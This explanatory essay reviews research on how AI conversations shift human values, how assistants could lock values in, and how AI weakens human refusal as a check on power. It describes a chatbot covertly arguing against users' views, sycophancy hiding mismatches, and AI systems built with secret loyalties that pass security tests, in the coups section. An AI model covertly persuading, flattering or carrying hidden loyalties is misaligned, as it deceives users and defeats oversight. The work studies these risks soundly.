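This is about as good as influence gets by the tests for value drift. People end up with more accurate beliefs because they have seen evidence, and most people would want that on reflection. They can keep the same values and act on them better. For example, a father may refuse to vaccinate his daughter because he thinks the vaccine is a plot. He already values her safety and needs only the facts to act on that value.

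*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the method also works in reverse. People are poor at spotting false claims, so whether a conversation improves their judgment depends mostly on those who build and instruct the AI.

### Do many brief shifts add up?

Anna might have thousands of conversations with AI over the years. Suppose each one moves her by the same amount in the same direction, and a fixed share of her total shift fades before the next. Her total shift, measured just after a conversation, then levels off at:

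largest shift = shift per conversation ÷ share that fades before the next one

If each conversation moves a person's values by 1 point and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next one, the total never exceeds 2 points. If only 1 percent fades, the total approaches 100 points. The long-run change therefore depends more on how much of the shift lasts between conversations than on how far each conversation moves them.

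In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, almost none of the effect remained after a single task. If that is typical, a thousand conversations would barely change Anna's ranking of values. The political results are less reassuring. If the remaining 1.9 points were permanent and every conversation worked as well as the first, ten conversations about the same policy would move her by 19 points. Later conversations would probably move her less, because she would already have heard the best arguments and her friends might argue the other way.

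In the best test so far, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a referendum, the covert version would change 1 percent of votes and the open conversation 21 percent. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing.

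This is good evidence that hidden persuasion on one political issue is hard to deliver. The chatbot found a chance to make its argument in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw the argument. Participants also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

The study by Velez and colleagues is much weaker evidence about whether repeated persuasion adds up, because it involved so little repetition. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings changed their views no more than others did. But over eight weeks they had an average of only 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the people with the fewest openings, and the persuasive part was usually only about 54 words long.

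An AI's steady emphasis on personal success would also spread more easily than an argument about basic income, because it could affect any conversation about work, family or money, and nobody would need to tell the AI to emphasize success.

Even a shift that fades in minutes can matter if someone makes a decision before then. Suppose Anna's brother accepts the job while achievement is on his mind. His priorities may be back to normal by dinner, but he has agreed to move abroad, and years in a new country among ambitious colleagues might change him more than the chatbot did.

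### Young people

Adults' answers to questions about their values mostly return to settled dispositions after something shifts them, which is a reason to expect most effects of AI on adults to fade too. Teenagers may be different, since they are still forming those dispositions.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 68 percent had asked AI for advice and a third had used it as a companion. Those who treated AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI for company. About 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person, so for most of them AI isn't replacing friends altogether.

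Other surveys suggest that use is common but far from universal. In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), 22 percent of Americans aged 14 to 29 used AI every day, 29 percent used it weekly and 19 percent never did. These figures had barely changed from the year before. In England, about 40 percent of young people turned to AI for advice, support or company, according to AFP's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025). Only 6 percent of those who talked to chatbots trusted them more than a real person. This may limit how much the advice affects them, although in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's opinion of a chatbot barely predicted how much it influenced them.

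*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) cites research in which values stayed fairly stable even through adolescence, with moderate shifts in particular priorities. But a 15-year-old who asks AI for advice once a week will have done so more than 150 times by 18, and the longest experiment on repeated use described here lasted eight weeks.

The missing study would follow thousands of people from about 13 into their twenties, with the same questionnaire on values every year and a record of what they use AI for. Comparing heavy users with light users wouldn't be enough, because ambitious or lonely teenagers may choose to use AI more. Researchers would need to randomize something, such as which of several ordinary AI assistants each school adopts, and then check whether pupils' values differ a year after they leave school.

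Such a study would need about 6,300 people in each group for a simple comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Rahman and colleagues had 50. Assigning whole schools would require even more people, since pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. If every assistant pushed young people in the same direction, as the three chatbots did, comparing assistants would miss the shared effect. Researchers would also need a group that used AI very little, which is getting harder to find.

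### Simulated people

Researchers could try to save ten years by simulating the teenagers with AI agents. They already build societies of such agents, giving each one a personality and letting them talk to each other. Atif and colleagues tested how well these agents represent people's values.

They created 1,238 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had one respondent's age, country, job, religion and position on Inglehart and Welzel's two axes. The personas held 3,895 conversations on subjects such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers, and each kept a summary of its past conversations to use in the next. Another AI model then judged which values each persona had expressed.

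| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas that expressed their assigned values at the start | 44% | 45% | 32% |
| Personas whose values changed later | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Moderate on both axes at the end (19.8% assigned) | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented at the end (10.3% assigned) | 18% | 37% | 39% |

Most of the personas in this society had the wrong values from the start. There were too few moderates and too many traditional, survival-oriented personas, so a researcher who used the society to study polarisation would start with many of the moderates missing. Few personas changed, which resembles the stability of real people's values, but the low rate is partly a result of how Atif and colleagues measured change. They compared each persona's first two conversations with its whole history, which included those two and averaged only about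 six conversations.

The models did better when the researchers left out the demographic details. In a smaller test of this approach with 82 personas, 71 percent of GPT-4o's personas expressed their assigned values. Perhaps the model had been portraying a stereotype of, say, an elderly farmer instead of the particular farmer in the survey.

The exact percentages are uncertain. When two people judged 40 of the conversations, their agreement with the AI judge was only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three models are also weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may play their roles better.

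Even a more faithful persona would be poor evidence of how people change. It doesn't grow up, fall in love or lose a job, and its "change of values" is a summary that a model generates and then takes as input. To find out whether simulated teenagers change as real ones do, researchers would have to compare the two, which would require the missing study of real teenagers who had used AI for years.

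## How AI could hold a society's values in place

Experiments on conversations with AI mostly test whether it changes what people think. AI could also keep people's values the same while the world changes. If this happened to a whole society, it could lead to value lock-in. A dictator might cause this on purpose, but two recent mathematical models describe how it could also happen by accident, through AI that does roughly what its users want.

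### An assistant that remembers who you were

Suppose Anna lives in an ageing town, where getting on with people increasingly means helping to look after the old. Her assistant learned her priorities when she cared mostly about her career, and it still plans her weeks and words its advice to suit them, which works against the town's influence on her.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has an assistant like this. The basic version has seven quantities:

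- V: Anna's values now.
- M: her assistant's picture of her values.
- E: the values that would serve her best in her present surroundings.
- v: how far E moves at each step.
- w: how quickly Anna learns from her surroundings. If w is 0.05, she closes 5 percent of the distance to E at each step.
- λ: how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her.
- α: how strongly the assistant pulls her towards that picture.

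In the simulations values have 60 dimensions, but a single line is enough to see how the model works. At each step:

change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

If E keeps moving at a steady speed, Anna and her assistant eventually move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. For the assistant to move at speed v, λ(V − M) must equal v, so it trails Anna by v/λ. Anna also moves at speed v, but the assistant holds her back by α times the gap between them:

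v = w(E − V) − αv/λ

Solving for her distance from E gives her lag:

E − V = (α + λ)v / (λw)

The table uses the paper's default settings, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05.

| AI influence (α) | Anna's lag | Her assistant's lag | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20v | 30v | 10v |
| 0.1 | 40v | 50v | 10v |
| 0.4 | 100v | 110v | 10v |

Even without AI influence, Anna lags 20 steps' worth of change behind her surroundings. The assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + α/λ, so it doubles at α = 0.1 and is five times as long at α = 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge it is really a kind of influence. An assistant that carried out Anna's instructions perfectly and never affected her views would have an α of 0.

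Surroundings can also change all at once. After a single jump in E, Anna covers half the distance to the new best values in about 14 steps with no AI influence, 25 steps at α = 0.1 and 66 at α = 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues describe a strongly influenced population as trapped after a large shock, but they followed it for only 120 steps afterwards. They also prove that the effect of any single shock eventually fades. So in the basic model, AI causes a long delay after a shock, and a permanent lag only if the surroundings keep changing, which is weaker than what people usually mean by lock-in.

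Nobody has measured α, λ or w for real people and assistants, and a step could stand for a day or a year. The direction of the pull is also an assumption. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, three chatbots all moved people towards valuing personal success, whatever those people had prioritised before.

### The trust trap

The last column of the table shows why Anna might not notice a problem. The assistant keeps learning from her, so it stays 10v behind her whether she is 20v or 100v behind the world. If she judges it by how well it understands her, it seems equally good in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

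They assume that people hand more tasks to an assistant that matches their values, and that both people and assistants do better when their values fit the surroundings:

share of tasks Anna hands over = exp(−5 × gap²)

how well her values serve her = exp(−2 × lag²)

Suppose E moves steadily by 0.02 per step. Anna hands over 82 percent of her tasks whether α is 0.1 or 0.4. Her values serve her 28 percent as well as the best possible values would when α is 0.1, but only 0.03 percent as well when α is 0.4.

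That speed is ten times the paper's default. At the default speed the two scores are 99 and 92 percent, so Anna loses little by being stuck in the past. The trap is serious only in a society that changes quickly, and powerful AI might produce such a society.

Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, makes the trap harder to escape. If flattery hid 90 percent of the mismatch from Anna, she would hand over 98 percent of her tasks instead of 82.

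An assistant can also affect what Anna knows about her surroundings. In an extension of the model, she sees a blend of the real world and her assistant's picture of her values. If the blend is half and half, her lag at α = 0.1 rises from 40v to 90v. The model leaves out the possibility that a real assistant could help her adapt faster by telling her about changes in the town that she would have missed.

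The equation for Anna's values also leaves out how much she uses the assistant, so the assistant would keep pulling her values at full strength even if she deleted it. Real people who come to differ from those around them sometimes work out why and change their habits.

### Local differences

People also influence each other. Suppose one community does best with values at +1 and another with values at −1, and neither set of surroundings is changing. If each person moves towards the other community's values with strength c, the first community settles at:

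w / (w + 2c)

The second community settles as far from zero as the first, but on the opposite side. With w = 0.05, weak social pressure (c = 0.005) leaves the communities at about +0.83 and −0.83. Strong pressure (c = 0.5) brings them to about +0.05 and −0.05, close to an average that suits neither.

Personal assistants do not affect this result. Once Anna's values stop changing, her assistant's model of them comes to match them, and the assistant no longer shifts them. The theorem therefore describes a risk from social pressure, and it applies to AI only under further assumptions.

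One such assumption is that developers build their own values into every assistant. If α is 0.4 and each assistant moves towards the developer's values as fast as it learns from its user, the two communities settle at +0.2 and −0.2 even if they never meet. Tomašev and colleagues also consider assistants that learn from each other's output, in which case two strangers' assistants can become more like each other than like their users.

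Countries' values have moved apart since 1981, even though it has become much easier to see how people live elsewhere. This is some evidence against strong social pressure, at least between countries. A shared AI provider would be a different kind of influence, though, because it could reach Australians and Pakistanis at the same time.

Personalising AI assistants could protect differences between people. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) reports simulations of 100 authors who all write with AI help. In these simulations, a fully personalised assistant preserved about three times as much variety in their writing as one that learned only from the group. But an assistant that learns only from one person may also make it harder for that person to change.

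### Slower institutions

So far Anna's values have had no effect on her surroundings. In reality, schools, courts and parliaments respond to what people value, so if people change slowly, institutions may too. Tomašev and colleagues add this with a number κ, which measures how quickly institutions move towards people's average values. If v₀ is the speed at which outside forces such as technology would move E on their own, then:

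speed of E = v₀ − κ × (people's lag)

Substituting the earlier formula for the lag gives:

speed of E = v₀ / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

With κ = 0.05 and the default settings, society moves at half its outside speed if AI has no influence. It moves at a third of that outside speed when AI's influence, α, is 0.1, and at a sixth when α is 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because people hold back their institutions as well as themselves.

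But people's lag is now much smaller, at 10v₀, 13v₀ and 17v₀ in the three cases, compared with 20v₀, 40v₀ and 100v₀ when institutions ignored them. By the model's measure, people are better off because they fit their surroundings more closely. "Stagnation" is the right word only if the outside forces were pushing society in a good direction. If a new technology was rewarding employers who spied on their staff, for example, slow institutions might be better.

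### Letting go at the right time

Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that holds its user back less when the user falls behind. The further Anna is from E, the faster α falls, and it returns to normal once she catches up. In their simulation of a sudden shock, this helped people move away from their old values when they would otherwise have stayed near them for a long time.

Lowering α alone left the assistant's picture of each person near their old values, so the assistant pulled people back towards those values when α recovered. Lowering α and speeding up the assistant's learning at the same time mostly solved this.

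Both adjustments depend on knowing how far Anna is from E, but E is a line in a simulation. In real life, somebody has to choose a stand-in for it, such as Anna's happiness, her success at work or what most people in her country believe. The adjustments would sometimes differ depending on the stand-in, and whoever chose it would be deciding what people should adapt to.

A simpler remedy, which doesn't require measuring E, is to have the assistant learn faster all the time. At α = 0.4, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts Anna's lag from 100v to 40v, and raising it to 1 cuts it to 28v. But an assistant that learns this fast might mistake one bad week for a change of character, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could make a system swing back and forth. Faster learning still seems the safer place to start, because a mistake about Anna's mood is easier to correct than a mistake about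 what her whole society should value.

### When the surroundings are wrong

All these results depend on treating E as the best set of values. By that standard, a Briton who hated slavery in 1750 was badly adapted, and an AI assistant would have helped him most by letting him get used to it. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting society can be a moral duty. They also concede that their model can't distinguish a healthy change from a harmful one.

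The pull from AI that did harm in the ageing town protects people when the shock is propaganda. Suppose a government fills the news with hatred of a minority for 30 steps, and people who join in get promoted. With the default settings, people with no AI influence move 78 percent of the way towards the government's position in that time, compared with 55 percent at α = 0.1 and 30 percent at α = 0.4.

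The adaptive assistant would do worse here. It would detect that people's values were far from what their surroundings rewarded, and it would stop holding those values in place just when people needed that support.

Strong influence isn't reliably good either. An assistant that remembered what a German valued in 1932 might have helped him resist Nazi radio a year later. If he had bought it in 1940 instead, it would have reminded him of his Nazi values after the war. An anchor's effect on people depends on what they valued when it took hold, and the model has no variable for whether they changed their minds for good reasons.

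### Counting the same opinion twice

Suppose a friend tells Anna that the new hospital is badly run. Anna repeats this to a chatbot that learns from its users. A month later, the chatbot tells her that people have doubts about the hospital, and she takes this as confirmation, although those doubts include her own.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this loop. A group of N agents, made up of one AI and N − 1 people, tries to estimate something that has a true value. The people talk only to the AI. At each step everyone gets a new piece of evidence, which is imprecise but not biased. Each of them keeps two estimates:

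- A private estimate, which is the average of that agent's own evidence.
- A combined belief, which also takes in what the others report. The more confident the others sound, the more weight it gives them.

The AI multiplies each person's reported confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂. These are levels of trust, unrelated to the learning speed λ in the first model. A trust level of 1 means counting someone's reported confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

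The mistake is that everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence. Suppose each person becomes more confident by one unit. The AI hears from all N − 1 people, so its confidence rises by (N − 1)λ₁. It reports back, and each person's confidence rises by λ₂ times that amount. The original unit has returned as:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

Nobody learns anything new from these echoes. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and new evidence eventually outweighs them. If it is above 1, the echoes grow faster than new evidence arrives, and the group settles on whatever its early evidence happened to suggest.

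With 100 people, one AI and both trust levels at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly the threshold. The group still approaches the truth but becomes far more confident than it should be. If both trust levels rise to 0.11, each round trip multiplies the echo by 1.21, so one unit of confidence grows to 6.7 after ten trips. If both are 0.09, it shrinks to 0.12 over the same ten trips.

The printed theorem mistakenly uses the symbol for private estimates where it should use the one for combined beliefs, which are what the proof is about. Private estimates can't go wrong in this way, because the average of a person's own unbiased evidence approaches the truth whatever anyone else believes.

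Qiu and colleagues say that above the threshold, the group is certain to lock in a false belief. Any belief that isn't exactly right counts as false, so the error can be small. Suppose single pieces of evidence are typically 10 points off. With 100 people and trust levels of 0.11, the paper's equations imply that the group would typically settle about 0.3 points from the truth, since even its early evidence came from many people.

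The loop is more dangerous when the early evidence is biased, a case the model excludes. If the first users share a prejudice, repetition of their views could outweigh better evidence that arrives later. Eugenics might have lasted longer if every doctor in 1920 had consulted an AI that learned from other doctors.

The number of users matters less than the formula suggests. A chatbot with a billion users would pass the threshold at tiny levels of trust only if it trusted each user as much as it would in a small group. Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each member of a crowd less as the crowd grows. If the AI gives the whole crowd as much weight as it would give one fully trusted person, (N − 1)λ₁ is 1, and the feedback grows only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Evidence from outside the loop, such as fact-checking or what an AI learns without human help, would also weaken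 the feedback.

The model assumes there is a true answer, so it fits Anna's view of the hospital better than her ranking of family and career. Moral realists could apply it to values directly. Anti-realists wouldn't call the resulting values false, but they could still worry that people become surer of their values just because they hear them repeated.

Feedback between people and AI can also be useful. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model a loop in which people, data and AI all improve when people rely on AI a little, but people and data get worse when people rely on it a lot. In their equations, without outside help such as education, someone who hands over 75 percent of her thinking to AI ends up with a ninth of the ability of someone who hands over 25 percent. Wu and colleagues haven't tested this on people and say the model isn't meant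 to give precise numbers.

### A simulated society

Qiu and colleagues also tested the loop with 100 simulated people, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. Each began with an opinion from a Reddit forum, for example on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring when she was ill. In every round, they consulted an "authority", the same model with access to the group's opinions, and then updated their own.

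The group began split into two camps on the Ginsburg question, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone agreed. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The instructions probably caused some of this. They told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and that they must take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, without calling the issue complex, so it isn't surprising that few of them ended up in the middle. Most people also need more persuading than the simulated person in one transcript, who thinks Ginsburg's pride damaged her legacy but decides, after consulting the authority once, that her resilience justified staying.

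Language models also tend to agree for reasons unrelated to this loop. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports that the variance of simulated agents' opinions fell by 44 percent over ten rounds even when they worked alone. In groups it fell by 70 to 86 percent, depending on who could talk to whom. So communication increases convergence, but a simulation that doesn't also test agents working alone will overstate its effect.

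The cause may also differ from the one in the mathematical model. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports that groups of language-model agents that start mostly wrong on factual questions end up confidently agreeing on a wrong answer, while those that start mostly right reach the right one. Hiding the agents' confidence from each other made no difference. The agents seem to follow the majority, whereas Qiu's equations depend on confidence that grows as it circulates.

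Including people may keep such groups more varied. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people kept more of it. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed groups. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that, when choosing whom to listen to, models pick peers with slightly more different beliefs from their own than people do. A simulated society may therefore mix opinions more than a real one would.

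### Evidence from real chat logs

To see whether something similar happens outside a simulation, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They used a language model to pick out the ideas in each message and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related ideas on neighbouring branches. Diversity is high when the ideas in people's messages come from distant branches. Most of the analysis covered the 2.5 percent of ideas most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

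If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. Qiu and colleagues found that it fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. When the researchers looked at ideas of every kind, diversity fell in both groups.

They also looked at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which had probably learned from more recent human writing. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure of diversity, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. Other measures mostly agreed, but one showed an upward bend at one switch.

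A further test followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for differences between them. All six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not.

This evidence is suggestive, though Qiu and colleagues call it early-stage. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on newer data. If it is better at writing cover letters, people will ask for more of them, and the range of ideas in their messages could shrink without anyone's values changing. Chatbot messages are also a poor record of what people care about, since Anna might discuss only spreadsheets with a chatbot for a month and still value honesty.

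A company with its own chatbot could run a much better test by randomly giving some users a version that learns from recent conversations and others a version that doesn't, then asking both groups about their values a year later. Qiu and colleagues suggest similar randomised trials.

### Training AI for values that change

Some researchers want to train AI to expect values to change. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and trained language models on each century's writing to stand in for the people of that century. The benchmark tests whether an AI can keep up with changing values, predict later ones, and interact with the simulated people without holding back changes in their values.

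The researchers compared retraining an AI on each century's values in turn with projecting past trends forward and training it on the forecast. On the prediction task, the best forecasting version scored 29.5 points against 23.3 for retraining under one standard training method, but 31.3 against 31.7 under another. The researchers call the results exploratory. Their simulated people also reflected real historical trends only weakly, and nearly all the texts are in English.

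Later work has added little. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the benchmark as an example of alignment that changes over time but reports no new results. According to the project's page, *ProgressGym* (2024), some functions of the public leaderboard are still under construction. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose training a very capable AI to break hard tasks into parts small enough for people to guide. They hope that if each part reflects human values, the whole will too, but they haven't tested the plan.

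ProgressGym also shares the main weakness of the first model. It scores an AI on how close it gets to the values people later held and, by design, makes no assumption about which changes were improvements. An AI built in 1900 to predict the values of 1925 would therefore have scored higher for recommending eugenics.

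## How human refusal limits the use of AI

Human values limit what an AI does when its plan needs someone's help and that person refuses. If an AI had recommended eugenic sterilisation in 1925, surgeons would still have had to operate, and some might have refused. The strength of this limit depends on how many people the plan needs and how easily others can replace them.

Whether a refusal does good depends on the values behind it. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas, Orval Faubus, defied a federal court and used soldiers to keep nine Black students out of a school. A machine that enforced the court's order would have let the students in.

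### What gives refusal its force

| Who refuses | What gives the refusal force | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | They control the model and the terms of sale | Rivals who will sell instead |
| Staff | They have scarce skills and inside knowledge | New hires, or AI that does their work |
| Customers | The company needs their money | Few alternatives, and each customer is a small loss |
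| Officials | Orders need their signatures and expertise | Superiors who can dismiss them |
| Soldiers | They are numerous and armed | Punishment, or weapons that need fewer soldiers |
| Voters | They can remove a government | Rare elections that cover every issue at once |
| Courts | Officials treat their rulings as binding | Judges' reluctance to overrule the military |

Most of the last column is about replacing those who refuse. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, so the protest hardly slowed the Pentagon. Google dropped its promise in 2025.

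Replacing nearly everyone at once is harder. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days.

Refusal can also work by alerting other people. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead, and the third official in line fired the prosecutor. But the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within a year. If Nixon could have given the order to software, there might have been no resignations to alert the public.

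### A model of refusal

Suppose an order needs n people, and each refuses with probability p, whatever the others do. Then:

chance that everyone complies = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person's chance of refusing, p, is 1 percent and the order needs 100 people, all of them comply 37 percent of the time. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five people, all five comply 95 percent of the time. To stop the order as often as the 100 did, each of the five would need about an 18 percent chance of refusing.

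The formula assumes that one refusal is enough to stop the order, which often isn't true. If it took more than ten refusals out of 100 to stop the order, it would practically always go through. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, the army went anyway, and Xu went to prison.

People also don't decide independently. They hear the same justification for an order, so if it looks fine to one of them, it probably looks fine to the others. Suppose nine orders in ten look routine and nobody refuses them, while the tenth looks criminal and each person has a 10 percent chance of refusing it. The average chance that a person refuses an order is still 1 percent, but adding more people doesn't make anyone more likely to refuse the nine that look routine.

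| Chance that everyone complies | 100 people | 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refusals at 1 percent | 37% | 95% |
| Average over routine and criminal orders | 90% | 96% |
| The criminal order alone | Under 0.01% | 59% |

On average, having fewer people now makes little difference, but it matters most for the orders that people find most alarming. Five people would probably carry out the criminal order, whereas 100 would almost certainly stop it.

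Refusal can also spread from person to person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how changing one person in a group can change what the whole group does. Suppose one soldier out of 100 refuses no matter what, a second refuses once one other has, a third once two others have, and so on. The first refusal then sets off all the rest. If a machine replaces just the second soldier, the third sees only one refusal and obeys, and so do the 97 after him.

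In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, a scientist told people to give a stranger what he said were painful electric shocks. When participants faced the scientist alone, 26 out of 40 continued to the highest voltage. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, only 4 out of 40 continued to the highest voltage. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant only helped, 37 out of 40 stayed to the end. Some participants probably suspected the shocks were fake, so the exact numbers are doubtful. But AI could put many more people in the helper's position, where someone or something else does the harm.

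Obedience spreads during coups as well. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that soldiers mostly try to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting each other, so plotters rush to a radio station to announce that they have already won. If they sound convincing, soldiers who would have resisted stay in their barracks.

### Seizing power without broad cooperation

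In March 1920, troops hostile to Germany's new republic occupied Berlin, and the politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Civil servants wouldn't carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and Kapp gave up after four days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a future Kapp might not need the civil servants or the workers. Davidson also discusses the argument, starting from how coups work without AI, in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

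- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of the law.
- People who build AI could give it a secret loyalty to themselves. A military robot might pass every security test and later obey its maker.
- A few people in a company or government could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

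One objection is that AI systems can refuse too. Developers already train them to refuse some requests, and could train them to refuse to help with coups. Suppose an order once needed 100 people, and copies of a single AI model now do 95 of the jobs. Because the copies are the same model, they will probably all refuse or all comply. If each of the remaining five people refuses with a probability of 1 percent, the model would have to refuse about 62 percent of the time to match the chance that at least one of the original 100 people would refuse. A well-trained model might refuse a blatant coup far more reliably than that, which would make it a better safeguard than people.

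Anyone who can retrain the model can remove this safeguard. Kapp would have had to persuade thousands of civil servants one at a time, but someone who controls a model can change every copy at once. The plotters could also tell the AI that the coup is a lawful response to an emergency, as plotters usually tell soldiers.

Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend several forms of oversight, including rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, shared access to the best systems and independent suppliers for critical ones. These could restore some of the protection that comes from needing many people to cooperate. If ten people from different institutions must approve any change to a military AI, and each has a 30 percent chance of refusing an illegal change, all ten would approve it only about 3 percent of the time.

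AI could also make plotters easier to catch. Instructions to software usually leave a record, unlike spoken conversations, and auditors could use their own AI to search millions of these records. But this works only if the plotters don't control the records.

Another objection is that armies still run mostly on people, and the plotters' opponents will have AI too. These are good reasons to doubt that such a coup is possible today. They are weaker reasons to doubt it in a country that automates its army over the next decade, because each step towards automation will probably look like a sensible way to save money or lives.

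### Institutions that no longer need people

Davidson's argument involves someone who wants to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any such person:

1. Governments and economies serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work.
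2. AI takes over more and more of that work, because firms and countries that rely on people fall behind those that don't.
3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people. Strikes and boycotts also lose force, because AI can replace the strikers and people have less money to spend.
4. Problems in one area make others worse. For example, companies that have replaced their workers can use the profits to influence laws and public opinion.
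5. People eventually lose the ability to influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

All of this can happen even if AI obeys its owners, as long as they keep choosing it over people because it does the job better.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the claim about dependence with states funded by oil. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so they tend to listen to citizens less. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

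Norway is a counterexample. It found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet politicians are careful with their pensions because they vote. So people can keep political power after their labour stops being useful, at least while others still run the country and enforce the rules. But Norway still needs its teachers, police and soldiers, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

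Wiblin also objected that if people own the AI systems, the profits will flow back to them and make them richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and still missed out on most of the new wealth. He admitted that he has no decisive argument, and that people might well go on receiving a small share forever. A small share of an enormous economy could make everyone rich, but they would depend on somebody continuing to respect their property.

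People without jobs would also have more time to protest. Duvenaud thinks governments would respond by restricting protest, because a state might not survive if 30 or 40 percent of the population could agitate full time. This is possible, but governments sometimes give in to large protests instead. However, protesters without jobs couldn't stop a city from working by going on strike, as Kapp's opponents did in Berlin.

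*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume technology will keep advancing without interruption. The assumption looks reasonable at the moment for AI's abilities, but an AI that could replace a judge may not be allowed to, because a country could reserve some jobs for people by law. Doing so would cost money and might weaken the country's military, so it would be easier if rival countries did the same.

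New forms of oversight might also help. Duvenaud wants to use language models to improve forecasting, government and coordination while people still have power. For example, a citizens' group could use AI to check a whole national budget, which no volunteer has time to read. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may need more AI to check the AI that governs them. Oversight can still work if the checkers are independent, since most people already rely on accountants and lawyers whose work they can't follow.

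Kulveit and colleagues are probably right about the direction of change, because institutions tend to neglect people they don't need. Their case for a permanent loss of control is much weaker, because it assumes that every safeguard fails and nobody repairs one in time.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers' refusals were tested in 2026. The Pentagon had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's involvement. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

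Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argues that current AI isn't reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights.

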